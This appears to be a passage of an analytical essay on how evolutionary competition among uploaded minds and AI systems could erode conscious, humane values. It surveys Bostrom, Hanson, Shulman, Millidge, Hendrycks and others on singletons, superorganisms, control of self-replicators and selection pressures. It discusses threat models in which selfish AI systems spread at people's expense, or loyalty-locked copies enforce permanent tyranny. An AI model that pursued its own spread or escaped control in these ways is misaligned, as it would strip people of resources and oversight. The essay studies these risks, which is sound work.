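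Christiano later linked this to "strategy-stealing", an argument from game theory. In some games, an extra move can never hurt, so the first player can adopt any winning strategy the second player might have. Similarly, if a fitness-maximizer finds a good way to gain influence, a eudaemonic agent with the same resources can copy it.

Copying may require little sacrifice even in a race across space. Suppose that carrying instructions to create happy lives on arrival slows a probe by one part in a trillion. At close to the speed of light, the probe would arrive less than four days late after ten billion light-years, and chance delays would probably matter more. The race also has to end, so a tiny handicap can't keep adding up forever. Sandberg notes that the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond about 5 billion parsecs, or 16 billion light-years, permanently out of reach.

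This is a strong reason to doubt that unregulated competition would favour fitness-maximizers, because it separates what agents do during the competition from what they want in the end. But the lawyer must still give up her evenings at the piano for as long as the competition lasts, and if consciousness itself uses a lot of resources, she may have to give that up too. Her plan would then be for an unconscious successor to create conscious beings later. There might be a great deal of happiness in that future, but she wouldn't experience any of it.

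The plan also requires the successor's values to stay fixed for the whole wait, which Bostrom doubts. A mind that has spent a thousand years suppressing every wish except growth may have trouble recognizing when to stop. Whoever stops first must also be able to defend what she has. If attackers in space have the advantage, the eudaemonic agents can never safely move resources from weapons to the things they value. Sandberg assumes that nobody can gain by seizing a settled system, because the defenders could destroy its resources first. That would deter an attacker who wanted the resources, but not one who only wanted the defenders gone.

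Waiting is an option only for agents with something to invest, which excludes an upload who earns just enough to pay for her computer. Even among the wealthy, patience doesn't guarantee good values, since a fanatic who wants to fill the universe with monuments to himself can wait as long as anyone. Christiano expects most people's long-term wishes to resemble the moral views they profess, but *Should we expect the future to be good* concludes that we have no principled way to put a precise probability on a good future.

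Joe Carlsmith returned to the problem in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He was concerned that some values might remain at a disadvantage even if people had learned to make AI systems do what they wanted. He contrasted consciousness, beauty and the prevention of suffering with "locust-like" values, which favour growth and power for their own sake. One commenter on the talk guessed that doing nothing about locust-like values would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value, but thought that serious precautions would be necessary if defence in space turned out to be difficult. This guess is far below the near-total loss that Bostrom feared, and much of the difference depends on whether people can keep what they have.

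### Has owning capital preserved power before?

Patient owners also have to keep up with the economy while they wait, and history gives some reason to doubt that they can. In his 2024 blog essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge considers people who hope to live off their investments while AI systems do all the work. Eudaemonic agents who own property but are less efficient than their rivals would be in much the same position.

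Millidge compares such people to the landowning aristocracies of Europe before the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they seemed ideally placed to benefit from industry's need for enormous investments. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had lost most or all of their importance, in some countries without violence.

Part of Millidge's explanation is that capital changed. Wealth had meant farmland, but factories, railways and mines now earned the highest returns. An aristocrat could in principle have bought a share of everything, but much of the growth came from new businesses that he could not easily invest in. Many industrialists started with a small loan and paid for their expansion out of profits. Millidge notes that even today no fund lets an ordinary investor buy a share of every new company.

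The owners also could not charge newcomers the full value of what they supplied. A landlord who knows that a field yields 100 can demand nearly all of it, leaving the tenant just enough to live on. The same land might be worth 1,000 to someone who wants to build a factory, but the landlord knows only farming and has to compete with other landlords. If he asks for 150, the industrialist keeps 850 and can invest it. Millidge expects AI systems to build up their own capital in the same way, even if humans own everything at the start.

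These losses compound quickly. Suppose the original owners receive only half of what their capital should earn each time the economy doubles, and newcomers take the rest. The owners' share shrinks by a quarter with each doubling, and after ten doublings they hold less than 6 percent. But the economy is then about a thousand times larger, so they are about 58 times as rich as they were at the start. Millidge similarly expects that humans could live in great abundance while their share approached zero.

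He adds that owners may have little control anyway. Managers know much more about a business than its shareholders do, and have more reason to care about it than someone who owns small stakes in many companies. Eudaemonic owners might therefore lose control of their wealth well before they lost the wealth itself.

When Millidge reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong in 2025, some readers thought his example supported the opposite conclusion, because the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families who kept their titles, and leaves out the French royal family and the many minor nobles who disappeared into the rest of the population. Nobody in the discussion had figures to settle this. Even if the heirs did well, that would show only that they avoided an absolute loss, since nobody disputes that their share of power collapsed.

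Several other writers expect existing owners to do much better. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces human labour will entrench those who are already powerful. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes a version of this argument in which AI does the work of entrepreneurs as well as employees. In that scenario, everyone has equally good AI advisers and earns the same return, so nobody's share of wealth changes. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* draws on the economist Thomas Piketty to suggest that large fortunes may even grow faster than smaller ones, because the rich save more and can afford better investment managers. The largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and the bigger the endowment, the higher the return.

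In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano agrees with Millidge about the past. He thinks the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world, but that there is a good chance AI will make the distribution of resources very long-lasting.

Much of this disagreement is about whether owners can find managers who are both capable and loyal. A reader of Millidge's essay suggested that humans would probably keep most of the capital if they had AI systems that were as good as any others and reliably on their side. It would be as if the aristocrats had started with a fixed share of the industrialists and workers, all fully devoted to making them richer. Uploads can get loyal managers more simply, by copying themselves. But a copy has only the original's abilities, and if a purpose-built mind runs the business better, the owner must either accept a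 lower return or entrust her wealth to a mind that may not share her values.

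## What could stop the process, and does it take a single world authority?

An upload who copies herself to guard her wealth may still lose it to rivals with other values. Bostrom therefore asks what a whole society could do if it foresaw that competition would eliminate eudaemonic agents. He argues that a vague feeling that the fitter type deserves to win is no reason to do nothing, because a plague that killed every mammal would be fitter than they were, and its victory would not be good. People also need not despair that evolution is unstoppable, because fitness depends partly on laws and customs, which intelligent creatures can change if enough of them act together.

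He sees only two ways to do this. A society could prevent fitness-maximizers from arising, or it could change the fitness function, the rule that determines which types multiply, so that eudaemonic agents do well.

### Would perfect copying stop evolution?

Evolution in nature depends on copying errors, but uploads could be copied with almost none. An upload is a file, so technicians can compare each copy with the original before running it. Error-correcting codes protect the file in storage by adding redundant information. The simplest code stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each stored bit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the result is wrong about three times in a million, and better codes make errors even rarer. Bostrom writes that engineers could also encrypt a replicator's instructions so that any random change would almost certainly destroy the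 replicator.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this idea further in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He was answering Perry Metzger, who had predicted that natural selection would continue as long as resources were limited and competitors could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky argued that these conditions are not enough. Corporations compete and go bankrupt, but a spin-off company inherits little of its parent's character, partly because a chief executive can't divide in two. If the resemblance fades after four generations, only four generations of selection can accumulate. Tiny self-copying machines could inherit their instructions perfectly, but if those instructions were encrypted, there would be almost no differences between copies for selection to work on.

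Yudkowsky used an equation that the American scientist George Price published in the 1970s. In the full form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives, the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz),

where z is an individual's value for the trait, w is its number of offspring divided by the population average, and Δz is the difference between its offspring and itself. The covariance measures how strongly the trait goes together with having more offspring, and is the part of the change due to selection. The other term is the average difference between parents and offspring, weighted by the number of offspring, and biologists call it transmission.

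Suppose 90 uploads play the piano for two hours a day and 10 never play. The average is 1.8 hours. Each pianist leaves one copy and each non-player leaves three, so the next generation has 90 pianists and 30 non-players, and the average falls to 1.5 hours. Every copy is exact, so the whole fall of 0.3 hours comes from selection and none from transmission. If each pianist's copy had also played six minutes less than her original, transmission would have lowered the average by another 0.075 hours, and perfect copying would have prevented only that part of the fall.

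If all 100 had been identical pianists, the covariance would have been zero, and perfect copying would have kept them playing forever. Yudkowsky's machines are close to this case, because a manufacturer builds them from one design. But people already differ, and Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some would upload, copy themselves many times and gladly give up leisure to get ahead. He sees no way to remove them beforehand that is both practical and ethical. If such people were one in a million and left 3 percent more copies per generation than everyone else, they would be half the population after about 467 generations, or 15 months at one generation a day.

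Bostrom also commented on Yudkowsky's essay when it appeared. Yudkowsky had listed what evolution needs to build complex adaptations, including high-fidelity inheritance over many generations and the frequent birth of a large part of the population. Bostrom replied that a disaster may not need any new complexity. Suppose every machine in a population has a circuit that stops it from copying itself after a while, and one mutant's circuit doesn't work. Its descendants could multiply without limit after a single step of selection. Similarly, in Hanson's model of the space frontier, a type of colonist that was rare at the start only has to become common, without becoming any more complex.

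This reply succeeds, and uploads meet Yudkowsky's conditions much better than corporations do. Uploads pass on their traits by digital copying, and at subsistence wages their births and deaths are frequent. In his example, a gene with a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population. That would take about 19,000 years for humans with 25-year generations and about two years for uploads copied daily.

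Still, perfect copying would limit how bad the result could be. Selection would have to end with a type of mind that already exists, and even the most competitive person alive today is presumably conscious and enjoys something. Bostrom's worse scenarios require minds unlike any human's, so someone would have to create them.

Uploads could change deliberately, or by accident even if they were copied without errors. Bostrom points out that combining modules from different minds may have effects nobody predicted. An upload can also become a fitness-maximizer by growing older or encountering a persuasive idea. Yudkowsky considered a mechanical equivalent, in which a faulty robot arm builds arms with the same fault although the instructions never change. He thought such faults would hardly affect how fast the machines multiplied. But habits and ideas also pass between uploads without appearing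 in the file that technicians check, and they can greatly affect how many copies an upload makes.

Engineers who want machines that can't evolve therefore have to restrict more than copying. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a proposal for controlling self-replicating machines in space, combines error-correcting codes with fixed neural weights, so that the machines can't learn while they operate. It would also prevent them from sending each other messages. These restrictions are sensible for mining equipment, but an upload who couldn't learn or communicate with others would have lost much of what the policy was meant to protect. Bostrom similarly objects to a society that bans enhancement, individual experiment and social change to keep out dangerous variants. He calls it a "fossilized world" and considers it undesirable in itself.

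Safety measures may also be a handicap. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that an encrypted replicator must keep decrypting its own instructions and can't adapt to new diseases or surroundings, so less careful designs might outcompete it. Prevention would then need worldwide enforcement, like any other restraint that puts those who adopt it at a disadvantage. Bostrom relies mainly on changing the fitness function and gives prevention a supporting role, for instance through laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

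### Should a society ban outsourcing or tax it?

Bostrom denies that changing the fitness function means helping the weak at the expense of the strong, because how a society is organized partly determines who counts as strong. Under his proposal, the law would need to restrain only those rivals that reduced the resources available to eudaemonic agents, and he doesn't want to make every occupation suitable for these agents.

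The crudest method would be to ban outsourcing. Suppose an upload could save 9 units a day by buying arithmetic, 3 by buying language and 1 by letting a module make her decisions. Under a ban, she would lose all 13. If the government instead taxed each outsourced function at 4 units a day, she would buy only the arithmetic, keeping 5 units and paying 4 in tax, and she would still speak and decide for herself. This is why Bostrom prefers a tax to a ban.

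The tax need not be high. Suppose the lawyer bills ten hours a day and plays the piano for two, while her rival bills all twelve. If there are equal numbers of each type, the government can transfer one hour's fee a day from each rival to a pianist. Both then have eleven hours' fees and can pay for the same number of copies, so neither type outgrows the other. The tax takes about 8 percent of the rival's income. It would have to be 15 percent if nine lawyers in ten were pianists, but less than 2 percent if only one in ten were. The tax is lightest when pianists are rare, though by then they may have too few votes to pass it.

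Deciding who deserves the subsidy is a more serious problem. If the government pays people to play the piano, selection will favour whoever can satisfy the inspector with the fewest resources, perhaps by running a routine that presses the keys without enjoying the music. Consciousness is even harder to subsidize because nobody has a reliable test for it. A government could avoid some of these difficulties by supporting verified copies of whole human minds, which are conscious if Chalmers is right about exact copies. But this would favour old kinds of mind over new ones that might be just as valuable, and a verified copy may still stop playing after the inspection.

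### Why does selection return at a higher level?

Suppose one region solves these problems and its neighbour doesn't try. Each begins with 500 eudaemonic uploads and 500 fitness-maximizers. The first region uses taxes and subsidies to make both types grow by 10 percent a year. In the untaxed region, the fitness-maximizers grow by 20 percent a year, while the eudaemonic uploads don't increase because they spend everything they earn.

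The tax keeps eudaemonic uploads at half the population in the region that adopts it. After 50 years that region has about 117,000 inhabitants, but the untaxed region has about 4.6 million, nearly all of them fitness-maximizers, and eudaemonic uploads make up only 1.3 percent of the combined population. The tax wastes no resources, and the two regions grow equally fast in the first year. The untaxed region then pulls ahead because its fastest-growing uploads make up an increasing share of its population.

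Bostrom describes this as selection reappearing at a higher level. Price's equation can represent it directly because, as Gardner explains, biologists can divide the equation's covariance into selection within groups and selection between them. The tax removes selection within the region that adopts it, but selection between regions continues, and only a policy that covers both regions can stop it. The exception is a region whose eudaemonic habits make it more productive, which therefore doesn't need a subsidy.

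The spread of farming may be a historical example. Assadi writes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. A band could keep hunting and gathering if it preferred to, but over thousands of years such bands had to move away, die out or take up farming. Assadi thinks most people probably wouldn't have chosen this outcome, but couldn't have coordinated to prevent it with Stone Age technology.

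Modern countries seem to have more freedom to keep policies that make them less competitive. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and, in Assadi's view, relaxing the restrictions would make these countries more competitive. Their neighbours have not conquered them as a result. Constitutions and religious customs also last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi warns that this freedom may be temporary. Technology has recently changed so fast that no winning set of institutions has had time to spread everywhere before conditions changed again. If progress slowed and incomes fell back to subsistence, selection between countries could become strict again. Uploads might face strict selection quickly, since they could have subsistence incomes and many generations a year.

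### Could a coalition defend itself instead?

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single power at the top, could control evolution. But the taxing region in the example still has 117,000 inhabitants, and its population grows every year. It is harmed only if its larger neighbour attacks it, takes resources it needs or frightens it into abandoning its policy.

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. He writes that a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent one. If defence is easy enough, a local government can ignore competitive pressure, which is an alternative to Bostrom's singleton.

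How easy defence must be depends on how long growth continues. In the example, the untaxed region grows faster than its neighbour. The neighbour would be safe for 34 years if it could hold off an enemy ten times its size, and for 87 years if it could hold off one a thousand times its size. Making the defensive advantage a hundred times larger adds only 53 years. But if growth ended before the untaxed region became large enough to win, the neighbour could remain safe indefinitely.

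Starting with more resources wouldn't help for long either. If a coalition began nine times as large as its rivals but grew by 10 percent a year while they grew by 20, it would fall behind in the 26th year. It would have to use its early lead to get something permanent, such as unbreakable defences or an agreement its rivals couldn't abandon.

A coalition of this sort is not a singleton as Bostrom (2005) defines the term in *What is a Singleton?*. A singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Even a government of the whole Earth wouldn't qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. A coalition may be well defended and still have powerful neighbours that it can't command.

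Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could stop the process is too strong if the aim is for eudaemonic life to survive somewhere. It is much more plausible if the aim is to use most of the reachable universe well, because a coalition that only defends itself will leave unclaimed stars to faster rivals. To stop those rivals, the coalition would have to control who may settle where, which would make it close to a singleton. A coalition content with what it has doesn't need that control, but it would lose the opportunity to use those stars well, which Bostrom considers a disaster.

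Assadi also uses the three conditions to set a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future, assuming that such a future is inevitable if none of them holds. Someone who gives each condition a 50 percent chance, if the earlier ones have failed, must put that probability at one in eight or higher. To get below 1 percent, they would have to give each condition a chance of about 80 percent. Assadi doesn't recommend specific figures, and his definition leaves open whether the unchosen future would be bad. But it is hard to dismiss the possibility without being quite confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

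### How little government would be enough?

Singletons, in Bostrom's sense, all share the ability to solve global coordination problems, but they may have little else in common. An emperor or a world parliament would qualify. So might a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and was otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. If all advanced cultures came to hold essentially the same values, that agreement could also be a singleton, even with no one in charge.

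He also imagines a moral code that is self-enforcing because it requires its followers to favour one another. Suppose an upload loses 10 units a year by following the code and would gain 30 from other followers' favours if everyone followed it. She is better off joining if half the population follows it, since she then gains 15, but not if only a quarter does, since she then gains 7.5. The code will therefore spread to everyone if more than a third of people follow it and collapse if fewer do.

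This works only if people can recognize hypocrites. If followers detected only 30 percent of those who pretended to obey, a pretender would lose an average of 9 units in favours but save 10 by cheating, so the code would fail even if everyone had started by following it. Bostrom therefore requires monitoring to be good enough, and expects lie detection and surveillance to make singletons easier to form. Encryption could make some types harder to form, especially those that depend on strong central control.

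The definition is so broad that any arrangement that reliably coordinates everyone counts as a singleton, which makes the claim that only a singleton can control evolution partly true by definition. The important part of the claim is that the rules have to cover every serious competitor, including those that do not exist yet. A lasting treaty could do this as well as an empire could.

A singleton would also have to work in space, where a signal may take thousands of years to reach a colony. Bostrom suggests that it give colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including a law that they pass on the same desire. It could wait to settle space until it knew how to do this reliably. This plan relies on the preventive measures he considered inadequate on their own, since the colonists' loyalty has to survive whatever they learn on the way. He expects such a civilization to be extremely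 advanced and its safeguards to keep improving, but he doesn't show that they would be good enough.

### What if the singleton turns bad?

Bostrom points out that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. A country can become a tyranny too, but it may then fall behind its competitors, and other countries may invade it or intervene. Some of its people can leave, new ideas can reach those who stay, and the sight of better societies abroad can encourage reform. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton. A good one might keep a variety of societies within its borders to reduce the danger.

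The danger could also be permanent, because the surveillance and mind control meant to protect the constitution from fitness-maximizers would also protect it from reformers if it were bad. Bostrom wants the singleton to be able to step in later if anything threatens its constitution, and to prevent internal challenges from overthrowing it. But a ruler can describe almost any opponent as such a threat. If the founders make the constitution nearly impossible to change, their mistakes may last forever, but making it easy to change may let selection eventually alter it.

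In the 2005 paper, Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He cites the long development from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nations and international organizations, and notes that both the League of Nations and the United Nations followed world wars. This prediction doesn't commit him to working towards a singleton. He doesn't estimate the risk that competition ends in a whimper or the risk that a singleton becomes a permanent tyranny. A person who considered these outcomes equally bad would have reason to oppose a singleton if she put the risks at 10 and 20 percent respectively, and reason to support one if the percentages were reversed.

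### Could uploads make a singleton easier to create?

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition among uploads might produce the means of ending that competition. He uses "superorganism" for a group of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He expects such groups to be far more productive than uploads who care mainly about their own survival.

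Suppose an uploaded lawyer produces 100 units an hour at her best but averages 30 an hour over a whole day, including sleep. Her employer saves a copy of her at her best. Whenever a short task arrives, he runs a fresh copy and deletes it when the task is finished, so his computers do 100 units of work an hour instead of 30. Hanson's spurs work in a similar way. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so, but the copies have to accept deletion, and any that care about themselves would rather escape.

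Copies' willingness to be deleted would also make it easier to improve minds by trial and error, as Sotala and Valpola noted. A superorganism could teach the same subject to thousands of copies by different methods and use the best students as the model for the next generation. Most changes to the software would leave copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. Members could also agree to limit their own numbers, which would let them keep the profits from a successful design without patents or courts.

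Shulman doesn't think this requires a new kind of person. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. An upload who holds the first view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, if another copy from the previous night carries on. Others might accept death for a cause, as soldiers do. At subsistence wages, even a modest productivity advantage would let such people price the rest out of the market.

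Countries that banned superorganisms would face the selection between regions described above. With economies doubling every few weeks, one country that allowed them might soon be strong enough to disarm the others. It might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90 percent of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved states once it had built new hardware.

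These same abilities make a singleton easier to create, because saved states solve the old problem of keeping police and soldiers loyal. A government could test one upload's loyalty exhaustively, staff its entire police force and army with copies of her, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its opinions changed. There might be as many of these officers as other residents. In terms of Price's equation, this method removes changes that come from learning as well as the copying errors that error-correcting codes remove. Shulman says it could be used to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He concludes that superorganisms raise the risk of a singleton with bad values and lower the risk of endless competition.

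Superorganisms that don't trust one another might still form a singleton by treaty. Suppose two states agree to stop developing dangerous technology, but neither will admit the other's inspectors because they might discover military secrets. Shulman proposes joint teams of uploads, with a copy from each side, running inside software whose code everyone can examine. All members see the same evidence, and any of them can raise the alarm. Their outside messages are public and too short to hide a code. After each inspection, the team returns to its saved state and forgets what it saw. More states could join until the treaty covered the world.

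Superorganisms would have a strong reason to try to cooperate, because competition could force all of them to adopt a risky software change that raised productivity, even if it sometimes caused insanity or altered their values. But selection might make uploads quite inhuman before they managed to cooperate, so Shulman recommends choosing and testing the earliest uploads carefully. The abstract of a talk he gave at Oxford in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, makes the same argument about any software that can replace human workers and copy itself cheaply, whether or not it comes from scanned brains.

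### Are shared values worth the cost?

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog. He accepted that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubted that shared values were an easy way to achieve it. He argued that in nature and in human organizations, values are usually well integrated within one animal's brain or one firm, but much less so across a family, a species or a nation. He took Shulman to assume that values are like a small file, which a large mind can easily store anywhere. Hanson thought they might be bound up with everything else a mind has learned. As different parts of a large organization adapt to different tasks, their values might diverge too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources.

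Replacing everyone with copies of one saved mind avoids this divergence, but Hanson expects it to reduce innovation. Copies who do tax law and copies who do surgery learn different things, and what they know may be hard to merge into one mind. An upload who is good on average may be worse at each job than the specialist for that job. He also suspects that minds designed to be even more loyal would lose something else, such as mental agility, because evolution has already adapted us well to working in loyal teams.

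Hanson thinks that property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains anyway. Before making a copy, an upload could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and cease to exist when it can no longer support itself. Farmers have long lived under similar terms, since those who couldn't get enough food from their land starved. Uploads would need property rights in any case to protect themselves from unrelated families, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort. He concludes that organizations would at most become somewhat larger than they are now, and he sees no reason to expect one that covers all of civilization.

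His criticism seems right about ordinary business. A market of loyal specialists who keep learning could well outperform identical minds who forget everything each evening. One reader of the post objected that members of a superorganism need not share all their values, as long as they all put their leaders' commands above their own lives. That would leave room for specialists, but someone would still have to make sure they stayed obedient as they learned.

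Contracts are less helpful between states, because a contract needs someone to enforce it and no court stands above the most powerful countries. The case for a singleton starts from this problem. Shulman's treaty requires only that each state can trust its own inspectors, so the parties don't need to share values. Reduced innovation would also matter less for inspectors, who have a narrow job and could still do it after forgetting most of what they saw. But people who wanted to break the treaty would keep learning new ways to hide, so states would have to keep retraining their inspectors and test their loyalty each time.

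## What changes if artificial intelligence comes before uploads?

Hanson's 1994 forecast assumed that engineers would learn to copy human minds before they learned to build artificial ones. Instead, AI systems already do a great deal of paid mental work, and nobody has uploaded a person. This doesn't refute the argument, since Shulman pointed out in 2010 that the same pressures would apply to any software that could replace workers and copy itself cheaply. But some steps in Bostrom's scenarios fail if the competitors were never people, because those scenarios describe what competition might do to people.

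### How far away are uploads?

The largest brain anyone has fully mapped is a fruit fly's. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map covers 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Researchers cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photographed them with electron microscopes and used AI to trace the neurons. The reconstruction still took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the male fly.

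Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a fly brain that the company Eon Systems ran as software in March 2026 and connected to a simulated body. The simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but it can't form memories because the model has no rules for changing the connections between neurons. A human upload with the same limitation couldn't learn new facts, such as a client's name.

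*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain, but an emulation also produces them through the same internal causes, which is what Bostrom's uploads require. A language model trained on someone's diary might write just as she does, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one.

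Researchers have run simulations that approach the human brain in size, but only with simplified neurons. They don't yet know which biological details an emulation needs, and no method has recorded every signal from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Mapping cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and about $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At the lower price, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

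The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The plan may not be feasible, and even a model that learned to predict brain activity might be only a simulation.

AI has moved much faster than uploading. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents at once in September 2026 on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. That is as many workers as John Smith wanted in Hanson's example, but these didn't require scanning a person. Lo and Zhao also used ChatGPT and Claude to derive several of their mathematical results, search the literature and prepare drafts, work that research assistants would have done a few years earlier.

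### Which premises carry over?

Copying is the part of the upload argument that applies most easily to artificial intelligence. A trained AI system is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. An owner who wants many copies to do legal work doesn't need to find a lawyer willing to be uploaded and copied.

Modules also become easier to obtain. In Bostrom's scenario, engineers first have to split minds into parts that work in other minds, while AI developers build separate tools from the start and train their systems to use them. A business can replace all of a lawyer's work at once, without finding a module that fits her memory and habits.

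The market works much as before, since Hanson's growth model already covered AIs as well as uploads. But uploads who arrive after AI may be unable to compete with it. Suppose the first uploaded lawyer costs 50 times as much to run as an AI lawyer, because her computer has to model all her neurons. Clients will pay her only what the AI costs, so no investor will lend her money to copy herself. Cheaper hardware won't help her catch up if it makes the AI cheaper too. The population explosion that Hanson and Bostrom expected might then never begin, and the few uploads who existed would live on savings, gifts or work for clients who preferred a human.

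An upload could try to reduce her costs by replacing parts of her mind with AI modules, as the humans do in Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace*. People could therefore still gradually lose parts of their minds, but only if they had already uploaded. Biological humans face a different danger. A human lawyer who loses her clients to an AI keeps her memories, feelings and love of the piano, but she loses her income and perhaps eventually the land and energy she needs to live.

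Bostrom's protections for individual minds are little help against competition from AI. Error-correcting codes and safety pacts can stop a person from changing into something she would have hated, but they can't stop customers from hiring an AI instead. Property matters more than it would for uploads, because a biological human can't survive on an income that only pays for a small computer. Subsidies are easier to target, because a government would have had to judge which uploads still enjoyed activities such as playing the piano, but it can usually tell a human from a machine.

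### Would there be any consciousness to lose?

Unlike Bostrom's uploads, which start out conscious, trained AI systems may never be conscious. In that case, a society made up almost entirely of unconscious machines could arise without anyone's mind deteriorating. If people kept a thousandth of the world's resources and these machines used the rest, the people would be as conscious as before, but Bostrom would still have reason to call the outcome a whimper.

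If AI systems are conscious and enjoy their lives, a world where they replace humans could be full of lives worth living. Many people would still regret the loss of humanity, but Bostrom might not. His judgment therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems have experiences, which no current test can determine.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models do not have feelings. In his account, feelings exist because things can go well or badly for a living creature. An organism dies unless it keeps finding food, repairing itself and avoiding danger. Animals evolved sensations that warn them early, such as a bitter taste that makes them spit out a poisonous berry before it kills them. A language model has no such stake in what happens to it. If the electricity fails, it stops until the data centre's staff restart it. Heylighen thinks people who sense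 feelings in a chatbot are making the same mistake as users of ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's remarks into questions.

This is a good reason to distrust what a chatbot says about its feelings, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbot has no experiences. Heylighen explains what feelings do for animals, and a functionalist such as Chalmers could reply that a system might have experiences without needing them for those purposes. Heylighen's criterion might also rule out feelings in uploads, because they depend on other people to keep their computers running, although an upload would still have copies of the brain circuits that produce pain and hunger.

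If Heylighen is right, an AI that had to earn its own electricity and repair its own computers would come closer to having feelings. Many people would consider such a system more dangerous than an obedient tool, but an economy run entirely by obedient tools would be the uninhabited society that Bostrom feared.

### Natural selection or selective breeding?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armed forces would shape AI systems through natural selection, and that selfish systems would be the most likely to spread. By "selfish" he meant that they would further their own spread at the expense of others, intentionally or not. Bostrom's fitness-maximizers are selfish in the same sense.

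Natural selection requires copying, variation, inheritance and differences in success. AI systems clearly meet three of these. Companies copy them, different training produces different behaviour, and customers and investors give some model families far more computing power than others. Inheritance is less certain because, although all copies of one model are identical, the next model is not a copy of the last. Its makers may reuse the old data, methods or even outputs, but they also change whatever they dislike. Lo and Zhao say that design determines how faithfully a policy passes from one AI generation to the next. They count a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, lasting from a few months to a year, so 25 to 120 fit into a human generation.

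Price's equation shows why the makers' changes matter. Suppose two model families are equally common. One spends 20 percent of its computing power checking that its work won't harm anyone, and the other spends none, so the average is 10 percent. Customers prefer the second family because it is faster, and it ends up with three times as many copies as the first. Selection alone would lower the average to 5 percent. But if the makers retrain both families to spend 15 percent, the average rises to 15 percent, because retraining adds 10 points while selection removes 5.

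People select AI systems much as they breed dogs, and Heylighen thinks this makes such systems decisively different from wild animals. He argues that wild animals inherit a drive to survive, gather resources and dominate their rivals because animals without it died out, whereas people select technologies for usefulness. Developers also train language models to give answers that users approve of, which favours submissive and flattering systems over domineering ones. He also rejects the common argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek power as a means to it. He says that working out the best means to an open-ended goal would take an impossible amount of computation. But an AI that manages a factory could work out that it needs electricity without finding the best possible plan.

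What counts as useful also depends on the buyer, and a company that wants to grow as fast as possible will buy the system that best helps it grow. The makers compete with one another as well. If those in the example lose customers because they retrained their models to be careful, rivals who didn't will supply more of the next generation. Hendrycks's argument relies on this competition among makers, so Heylighen's description of today's selection doesn't refute it.

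Heylighen's argument is even weaker against Bostrom, because the mindless outsourcers didn't need to be selfish. Customers keep buying the arithmetic module in Bostrom's scenario because it has no desires and does exactly what they ask. Even if AI remains perfectly submissive and feels nothing, as Heylighen expects, it could take over nearly all the work that conscious people once did.

For now, AI development is more like breeding than natural selection. That could change if competition left developers little choice about what to breed, or if AI systems began to maintain and copy themselves.

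### Could selection favour AI that helps people?

Lo and Zhao ask what would happen if natural selection did shape AI. In their model, an instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI system. A lineage is a set of instances that inherit the same policy, such as one company's family of models. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people, such as public health, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to make more instances. Both terms describe behaviour, so an aligned instance need not care about anyone.

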